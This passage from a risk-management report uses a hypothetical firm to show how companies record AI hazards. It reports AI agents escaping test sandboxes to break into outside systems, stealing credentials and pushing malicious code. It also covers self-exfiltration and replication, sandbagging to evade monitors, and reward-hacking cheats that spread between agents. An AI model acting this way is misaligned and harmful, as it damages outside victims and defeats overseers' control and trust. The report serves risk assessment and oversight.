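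Developers can miss abilities too. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI got this result mostly by telling the model to hide, so it does not show that Astra conceals its abilities without being told to. Still, it makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software.

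Fennick has an easier defence that does not depend on knowing what the model can do, which is to deny the summariser an internet connection and the ability to run programs. This is the best available control for many uses. It helps less with the coding system, which has to run programs to be useful and may depend on a sandbox that a stronger model can break.

### The four tests for an unplanned capability

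A list of uses fails most of the four tests for this hazard, and reviewing the list more often would not change that. Naming the hazard is the easiest part. For cyber-attacks, Fennick could adopt OpenAI's definition of Critical, which is specific enough, but it would still have no name for an ability that no developer has thought to track.

To give the hazard a record, Fennick would need an entry for the model that includes the developer's ratings.

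Fennick could estimate the hazard's size only roughly, by combining the developer's test results with what its own systems can read, change and run. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands for such estimates, such as powers of ten, because there is too little history for precise probabilities. A band might be enough to decide whether the coding agent needs a second layer of protection, but it would be a guess for any ability that nobody has tested.

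The developer and the customer each own part of this risk. After its August finding, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. As the customer, Fennick would be responsible for postponing the upgrade or taking tools away from the coding agent.

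## Models that get out of training and testing

Fennick could decide when to move its coding system to Astra, but customers have no such choice about a model that is still in training or testing. Such a model can also do harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Escape, self-exfiltration and theft

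A test escape happens when an AI agent reaches real outside systems from an environment that should have confined it. Self-exfiltration happens when a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. An agent can escape without its weights because its commands usually run in a sandbox, while the model that produces them runs on other machines, which hold the weights. If an agent gets from the sandbox to the internet, the developer can still stop it by shutting down the model, but the developer cannot shut down a copy whose weights have left.

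A copy of a model's weights does nothing until a computer runs it, so in autonomous replication the model also obtains computing power and keeps copies of itself running without human help. Eisenberg and colleagues include this danger in their "self-proliferation" scenario.

People can steal weights too. The result resembles self-exfiltration, and some defences work against both, such as encrypting the weights and limiting how much data can leave the network. But a company that expects only human thieves will watch its staff and outside connections, and may not consider that an attack could begin in its own tests.

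### Harm before there is a use

A developer might be testing how well its new model can attack software when one of the test agents gets onto the internet, breaks into a hotel's booking site and takes the guests' data. The model would not be in the use-case list of the developer, the hotel or Fennick. The developer has not chosen a use for it, and the hotel may not use AI at all. Fennick buys an older model from the same developer, so its three entries are still correct.

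Developers often run such tests with fewer safeguards than their products have. They want to know the most a model can do, so they switch off the filters that would normally block attacks on software. Preventing harm outside the test then depends more on the barrier around it.

### What the testers disclosed

The fullest accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests. They include OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

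| Who ran the tests | When the agents acted | When the tester noticed | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8–13 July 2026 | 19 July | Hugging Face, and account holders on four other services |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | Three organisations |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | Another outside party |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | People and projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code |

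OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model it never intended to release. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they obtained it on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The research model was responsible for most of the activity.

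Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were involved until 20 July, after an alert about its research network, where agents had also gained administrator access.

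OpenAI had longer to act than the eleven days between 8 July and the alert. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents access the internet without permission during training. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an earlier alert about a test, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, and two days later it resumed its cyber tests. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that incident did not know how significant the agents' actions were.

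OpenAI's chronology of the intrusion lists stolen credentials, code and datasets, but no model weights. The company stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family, so even the developer had trouble listing every copy of the model it was running.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found six in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the three incidents.

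Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search missed. Anthropic found it while gathering transcripts for outside reviewers, then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. That result is reassuring, but the January incident shows that a developer can go about seven months without knowing about an escape.

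AISI found that agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

AISI's agents went beyond their task, but they did not break out of the sandbox, because AISI had given them internet access on purpose. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) groups the case with the escapes anyway. It also reports two more OpenAI incidents, in one of which a model broke into a real website. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), another OpenAI model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, and OpenAI paused that model before release.

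### A faulty test or a tendency of the model

An escape requires a way out and an agent that takes it:

probability of escape = probability of a way out × probability that the agent takes it

An ordinary security register can record the hazard if the main problem is that the test environment has a way out. The entry would be "test machines can reach the internet", the head of infrastructure would own it, and the control would be to check every connection before a test starts. But if the main problem is that the agent will use a way out when one exists, the hazard belongs to the model and is present in every environment where the model runs.

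Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, the test machines had internet access that neither company knew about. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, so Claude at first treated the real companies it found as part of the exercise. All four incidents happened in Irregular's tests, and the search of 481 million transcripts found nothing comparable elsewhere. This is good evidence that the faulty set-up was the main cause.

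A false belief about the test cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that it had reached a real company's systems. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Each model was in a different test, so Anthropic is right to be cautious about comparing them.

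OpenAI's case is stronger evidence of a tendency, because its agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test's own infrastructure became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, as did unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI says that training then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the later behaviour more likely.

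Outside investigators also found signs of a tendency. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some joined after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

But OpenAI's test also encouraged this behaviour. Some of its tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products and says would have detected the behaviour. A better test might have prevented the incident even with the same model.

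AISI's results allow a comparison of models in the same study. Only one of the 10 runs with unapproved actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine involved Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unapproved actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference looks large, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI had also worded the task wrongly in some runs, which led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where the task was worded correctly.

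A developer could separate the two explanations more cleanly by putting an older and a newer model in the same deliberately weakened sandbox and counting how often each one gets out. Suppose the older model gets out in 40% of runs and the newer one in 4%. Since a way out is always available, these figures would mostly measure whether a model takes it.

Suppose also that 5% of the developer's ordinary test environments have such a weakness by accident, and that the models behave there as they did in the weakened sandbox. The chance that an agent escapes is then:

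Older model: 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

Newer model: 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%

A security register that describes only the test environments would be the same for both models, although an escape is ten times as likely with the older one. The register therefore does not show how large the hazard is. The developer could fix this by recording each model's results next to the entry for the environment.

A low figure from such a test could be too optimistic if the model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

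The two probabilities in the formula are also less independent than they look, because a capable model can create its own way out of a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did. A sandbox that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for Astra. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

### Whose register could have held the event

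The developer is in the best position to record the hazard because it knows which models it is testing and can stop the tests. Anthropic's risk report shows that a developer can keep such a record. The report is organised partly by the ways a model could cause serious harm, addresses unreleased models, and lists model weight security and test sandboxing as separate safeguards.

Such a record would still have needed correct facts. Anthropic's tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, and both companies were wrong about its internet connection. An entry of "no internet access" in Anthropic's register would therefore have been false. The entry would have been more useful with the date and result of the last check.

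Hugging Face, the victim, could have recorded the harm in its security register but not the source. An entry such as "an intruder steals credentials" would have covered the harm, and the same defences help whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. But the company could not have known that OpenAI was testing a particular model that week, or estimated how likely that model was to escape. An inventory of the AI it used would not have helped, since the attack did not come through any of those systems.

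OpenAI says that the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked, so a customer like Fennick would have had little to record and could have left every score in its register unchanged. In advice to organisations that deploy agents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

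The tendency matters to customers because a model may still have it when the developer releases it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has extra safeguards so that anyone can use it. If Fennick ran its coding agent on Fable, Mythos's behavior in tests would be relevant to Fennick's own sandbox, though the safeguards might reduce the risk.

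A shared record of incidents would help all three. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Developers could then learn from faults in each other's tests, but they would also have to publish how many tests they had run before anyone could calculate an incident rate.

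### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU's AI Act could make some of this record-keeping compulsory, but it is unclear whether the Act covers the tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents' attacks. The Commission's AI Office had asked both companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how their models are used. It asked because it considered the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

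As of 6 December, the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research activities, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to incidents that happened during testing. The exemption is meant to let laboratories study a model without first meeting every rule for a product. But if the exemption covers these tests completely, a developer could assess the risk badly and harm an outside company during a test without breaking the Act.

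Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter suggested another interpretation to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument for exemption seems stronger for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. If the exemption applies, the Act will have the same gap as the US federal inventories, which leave out most research.

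### The four tests for an escape

Test escapes and self-exfiltration are both easy to name in a risk register, but the names have to stay separate. Calling every incident an "escape" would mix AISI's case, in which internet access was deliberate, with cases in which a barrier failed.

A developer can record both hazards if it counts each test as a use, but victims and customers cannot, because they may not know that the model exists.

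The size of the hazard is much harder to establish. Anthropic's first review found an incident in about one of every 23,500 runs, while AISI found unapproved actions in one of every 12. The models, tasks and internet access differed, so neither rate is a reliable guide to the next model. Severity is also uncertain, since an escaped agent might reach almost anything connected to the internet. These incidents do not give even a rough rate for self-exfiltration.

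A developer's senior management can own both hazards if it has authority over the model, the test environment and any outside partner, and if it hears what each team has seen. That reporting did not happen at OpenAI between May and July. The owner can shut down the model and help the victims after a test escape. After self-exfiltration, it could still warn others but could not be sure of recovering every copy of the weights.

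## Failures shared by many deployments

Some failures become dangerous because many deployments have them at once, unlike an escape, which begins with one model in one test. A correlated failure happens when several deployments fail together because they share a cause, such as the same model.

### Twenty uses and one shared fault

Suppose Fennick grows from three AI uses to twenty, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a month. The expected number of failures is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a month, or one every five months.

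If the uses fail independently, the probability that exactly k of them fail in the same month is:

(number of ways to choose k uses from 20) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k)

Adding this up for every k from 10 to 20 gives about 1.7 × 10^-15, so Fennick would never see ten uses fail together.

Now suppose that all twenty uses run on one model, and that each month there is a 0.005 probability of a fault in the model that stops all of them. To keep each use's total at 0.01, its probability of failing for reasons of its own in a month without a shared fault, q, must satisfy:

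0.005 + 0.995 × q = 0.01

This makes q about 0.005025. The probability that ten or more uses fail together is about 0.005, roughly three trillion times higher than before. Yet each of the twenty register entries still has a likelihood of 1% and the same severity, owner and control.

| In one month | Independent failures | With a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given use fails | 1% | 1% |
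| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 18% | 10% |
| Probability of three or more | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Probability of ten or more | 1.7 × 10^-15 | 0.5% |
| Variance of the number failing | 0.198 | 2.07 |

With a shared fault, Fennick would have fewer months in which anything goes wrong, so it could seem safer based on its experience. The chance of five years passing without a shared fault is 74%.

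If every failure does the same amount of harm and the harms simply add up, Fennick suffers the same harm on average in both situations. The difference between the situations matters when total harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, Fennick's staff might be able to do the work of two failed uses by hand, but not of three or more.

The variance measures how far the number of failures spreads around its average. For n uses that each fail with probability p, it has one part from the individual uses and another from the pairs:

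variance = n × p × (1 − p) + n × (n − 1) × c

Here c is the covariance between the failures of two uses, which is the probability that both fail minus p². If the uses are independent, c is zero and the variance is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.198. With the shared fault, any two uses both fail with probability 0.005 + 0.995 × q², or about 0.005025. Subtracting p² = 0.0001 gives c ≈ 0.004925. The 380 ordered pairs add about 1.87, bringing the variance to about 2.07.

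Adding more uses would not solve the problem. The variance of the share of uses that fail is the variance above divided by n²:

variance of the share = p × (1 − p) / n + c × (n − 1) / n

As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches c. With 2,000 independent uses, the share that fails would typically differ from 1% by about 0.2 percentage points. With the shared fault, the standard deviation of that share stays at about 7 points no matter how many uses Fennick adds. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for AI models that vote on an answer. There too, a lasting correlation keeps the variance above zero.

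### How deployments come to share failures

Deployments can share a failure through at least four channels:

- **The same model.** If Fennick's model misreads an unusual clause, every system that relies on that reading will be wrong.
- **The same supplier.** Two different models can stop together if they run in the same data centre. Users notice an outage at once, whereas they might not notice a wrong answer for months.
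- **Similar training.** Different developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may make the same mistakes.
- **Influence between agents.** One agent reads another's work and copies a mistake or a forbidden shortcut.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes a similar distinction between risks from one widely used model and risks from several models that fail together. It criticises the EU's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. A small model built into critical infrastructure could fall below the Act's computing threshold and still cause widespread disruption.

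### When employers share a hiring algorithm

Monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

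If both firms use the same algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, without an independent ranking that might correct a mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better on average when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

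Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgment and that each firm does best to use, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can be very small. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1, and each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm. The two hires are worth 4.483 in total on average if both firms use their own rankings and 4.472 if both use the algorithm, a loss of about 0.3%. Neither firm has a reason to switch back, because it would average 2.229 instead of 2.236 if its rival kept the algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture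 does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The effect on individuals can be much larger. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it with a ratio:

share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ share expected if the failures were independent

If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, 1% of good applicants should be refused by both. If 4% are actually refused by both, the ratio of observed to expected joint refusals is 4.

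To test whether shared training data raises this ratio, the researchers trained models for different prediction tasks on German credit records and US census data. In one version, the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, from separate samples. The error rates were almost identical, but sharing the data generally increased the number of people whom every model failed, so a register of error rates would not have shown the difference.

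Sharing a pre-trained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared base were less likely than models trained from scratch to fail on the same people. So a shared component is a reason to look for correlated failures, but does not prove that there are any.

Hiring data gives more direct evidence. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played short online games, and pymetrics' models used the results to recommend which applicants employers should consider. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The study counts these as rejections because each position attracted about 2,400 applications and staff could not review them all.

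Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The study's own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also finds that significantly more people were rejected everywhere than would be expected if the rejections were independent. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. It also used 42 of its models at more than one company.

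For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. This makes sharing a vendor a more plausible explanation, but does not isolate its effect, because the two datasets also differ in job level, location and type of outcome.

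*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of exclusion from every opportunity, partly because some applicants may be unsuitable for every job they try. The pymetrics study tested this by running 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But few people can apply for hundreds of jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic number of positions, applicants had to apply for 25 to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

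### Shared errors in different models

Choosing a different model from its competitors may not protect an employer from this, because different models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models, two wrong models gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

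Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, each employer picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none, although some of the gap is presumably due to real differences between applicants.

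Comparing models' shared errors with random choice can overstate how correlated their failures are, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong answer was. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement on errors than chance and 1 means the maximum.

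The study also measured how much the models' writing differed, using a compression program that finds repeated patterns in text. The most similar pairs of models scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Choosing very different models may therefore cut the overlap in errors beyond chance by about half, though the study shows only an association. The correction for chance also has a drawback for a company that wants to know whether its systems will fail together. If every model tends toward the same wrong answer, the correction treats that as chance, but the company still gets the same wrong answer from all of them.

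If models lacked the same pieces of knowledge, they should get groups of related questions right or wrong together. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports little sign of this across 24 models, beyond differences in overall skill. The largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small model, so part of what looks like shared ignorance may come from the test format. However, the analysis looks for links between questions, so it does not rule out that two models give the same wrong answer to a single question.

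Other results suggest that extra models add less than their number implies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine models to judge answers and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Fennick's twenty uses with the shared fault have a correlation of about 0.5, so by the same formula they vary as much as two independent uses would.

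### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up faults from each other. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to use special tricks to pass the test, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that produced the answer the faulty test expected.

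When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. Early warnings worked better. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one honest agent warned the group and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

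Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and placed one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule.

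In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are therefore strong evidence that cheating can spread, but they don't measure how often it starts or spreads in companies. They also expose a weakness in assessing agents one at a time. If Fennick tested its coding agent alone and entered a 7% chance of cheating, that figure could be far too low for a team of agents that read each other's work.

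### Nagaraj and Lee on common shocks

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, offer a general account of these problems. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but their August paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They model a fleet of AI agents that share a model:

harm from one agent = its exposure × common shock + its own separate harm

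The common shock has size M and happens with probability p. The agents' exposures to it average 1. Their separate harms have mean μ and finite variance, and are independent of each other and of the shock. As the fleet grows, the average of the separate harms approaches μ, but the shock still affects the whole fleet.

Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases. If they look at the worst 5% of periods, and the shock happens in no more than 5%, the result for a very large fleet is:

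average harm per agent in the worst 5% of periods = M × p / 0.05 + μ

In their example, M is 1, p is 0.03 and μ is 0.15. The average harm is 0.75 in the worst periods and 0.18 over all periods. The shock occurs in three fifths of the worst periods, so it contributes 0.6 of the 0.75. Without a common shock, the average harm in a large fleet's worst periods would fall to 0.15, which would then also be the average over all periods.

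Something similar happens at Fennick if it adds very many uses to the shared model. A shared fault happens in 0.5% of months, so months with a shared fault make up half of the worst 1% of months. In that worst 1%, about half of all uses fail on average, compared with 1% over all months.

The proof is sound, but most of the conclusion follows from the assumption that one shock hits the whole fleet. The proof does not show that such shocks happen or how often. Nagaraj and Lee state that all of their parameters are illustrative. They also point out that an organisation may have seen at most one fleet-wide failure in its history, so the most important number is also the hardest to estimate. Exposure can also vary across the fleet. If Fennick moved two of its uses to each new version before the other eighteen, a fault that appeared immediately would stop only those two.

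Another result shows that harm can rise across a whole fleet even when no two agents share a model. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers. If the agents' own harm averages μ, the fleet's average harm is μ / (1 − λ). With μ at 0.15, average harm rises from 0.167 to 0.375 if λ rises from 0.10 in calm periods to 0.60 under stress.

Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that λ rises under stress a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents followed the crowd less than human finance professionals did. When instructed to maximise profit, the agents began to follow the crowd when it was profitable, but they still passed up most of those opportunities. Vaid's experiments show that agents can strongly influence each other, but the experiments do not test the effect of stress.

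In a model of faults that pass from agent to agent, an outbreak stays small if each affected agent passes the fault to fewer than one other on average. At an average of two, an outbreak can reach about 80% of a large fleet. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 20% of the fleet, but only if the fault has no route between groups. Separate passwords and tools would not stop a cheat from spreading through a file that every agent can read.

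### Existing controls and second suppliers

Many companies already keep a register of suppliers whose loss would stop important work, and Fennick could add its model supplier. This works well for outages because the entry has a clear name, Fennick can estimate the likelihood from past outages, and whoever manages the contract can arrange a backup. The register also helps with other sudden losses, such as when US agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's models.

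It works less well for wrong answers. As in the federal inventories, entries for two vendors can hide the fact that both use the same model. Models from different suppliers can also share errors, and agents inside Fennick can influence each other without involving any supplier. Nagaraj and Lee would have an organisation list the model, prompts, tools and access credentials that its agents share. Fennick could learn from this list that twenty uses could fail together, but not that the monthly probability is 0.005.

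Another objection is that one well-secured model may be better than several weak ones. Suppose Fennick could split its twenty uses equally between two weaker models, each with a 1% chance of a fault in a given month, instead of using one with a 0.5% chance. If the faults are independent and nothing else goes wrong:

| In one month | One stronger model | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing at least ten uses | 0.5% | 2.0% |
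| Probability of losing all twenty | 0.5% | 0.01% |

Splitting Fennick's uses between two models makes a large failure four times as likely but a total failure fifty times less likely. Fennick should choose the stronger model if losing ten uses would already be a disaster, and split the uses if it could survive with ten working but not with none. So the objection is right in some cases, and a company can tell whether it is in one of them only by looking at its uses together.

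A single strong model can also be more accurate than a group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the vote could fail even when some models had the right answer.

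Switching to different models may achieve little against wrong answers, because models share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though it compared them on only 46 questions. Switching can help more with other failures. A second supplier with its own data centres can protect against an outage, and an attack designed for one model may not work on another.

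Fennick could measure how much its models' errors overlap on its own work. Suppose it runs two models on the same 200 contracts and each misses a liability clause in 6. If the errors were independent, they would both miss the clause in an average of 0.18 contracts. If they both miss it in 3, the second model catches only half of the first one's mistakes. The second model is still useful, but it gives much less protection than two separate error rates of 3% suggest.

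### The four tests for a shared failure

The term "correlated failure" already exists, and NIST mentions monoculture, but a company needs a separate name for each way failures can become correlated because the controls differ. For example, a backup supplier helps during an outage but doesn't stop agents from copying each other's cheating.

A risk register that lists only uses of AI has no entry for any of these hazards. Adding an entry for each shared model or supplier would cover the simplest cases. To cover influence between agents, the company would also have to record which agents read each other's output.

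The severity is easier to estimate than the likelihood. Fennick can count the uses that depend on a model and work out what losing all of them for a day would cost. It can estimate the likelihood of an outage from the supplier's history, and the likelihood of shared errors from tests like the one on contracts. A rare fault in the model itself leaves almost no data, but Fennick could still try a range, such as 0.1% to 1% a month, and check whether a backup is worth buying at each end. If the answer is the same at both ends, it does not need a more precise figure.

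When a hazard is confined to one company, the managing director can own it, choose suppliers and pay for backups. No single employer can own the hazard that pymetrics' applicants faced, because each sees only its own rejections. The vendor could calculate how many people its models reject at every employer they apply to, and so could a regulator with access to the vendor's data.

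## Models as insiders

Pymetrics' models could only recommend applicants. Many companies now give AI agents accounts, passwords and permission to act, much as they would a new employee. Security staff have long worried about insider risk, the risk of harm from an actor who holds legitimate access. An insider may cause harm deliberately, like a bookkeeper who pays company money into a private account, or by mistake, like an engineer who deletes the wrong database.

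A model becomes an insider once it runs in a system that has permissions inside the company. Escaping from a test environment is a different hazard, because the agent has to get past a barrier.

### What carries over from people

Access, trust and opportunity carry over almost unchanged from human insiders to AI agents. A bookkeeper has access to the company's bank account, colleagues trust them enough not to check every payment, and a busy day gives them an opportunity, since a false payment could go through before anyone looks. The same is true of an agent that pays invoices, and the usual precautions help with both. The company can grant only the access a job needs, keep a log, and require a second person to approve large payments.

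An AI agent's reasons for doing harm differ from a human insider's. Employers look for debts and grudges, and the prospect of dismissal or prison deters many people. An agent has no debts, but it may do harm because it misread its task, because an outsider hid an instruction in a document, or because training gave it a goal that its developer did not intend. Unlike an employer, a developer can test a model with thousands of simulated opportunities to do harm before granting it real access, although the model may recognise the tests.

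An agent's identity is also less clear than an employee's. An employee is one person with one contract, but "the agent" could mean a user account, the software around a model, or the model itself, and each can change without the others. When Fennick's supplier replaced the model it sold as Tern, the new model inherited the permissions granted to the old one.

A person can also be in only one place at a time. Suppose a clerk at Fennick pays 20 invoices an hour, each for up to £20,000, and something goes wrong for three hours before anyone notices. That could affect at most 60 payments, worth up to £1.2 million in total. Ten copies of an agent working at the same pace could affect up to 600 payments, worth up to £12 million.

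The risks from human and model insiders can combine. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that an employee with the right permissions could redirect a company's internal AI system towards harmful goals, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. The log might record only what the agent did.

### Three approvals for one agent

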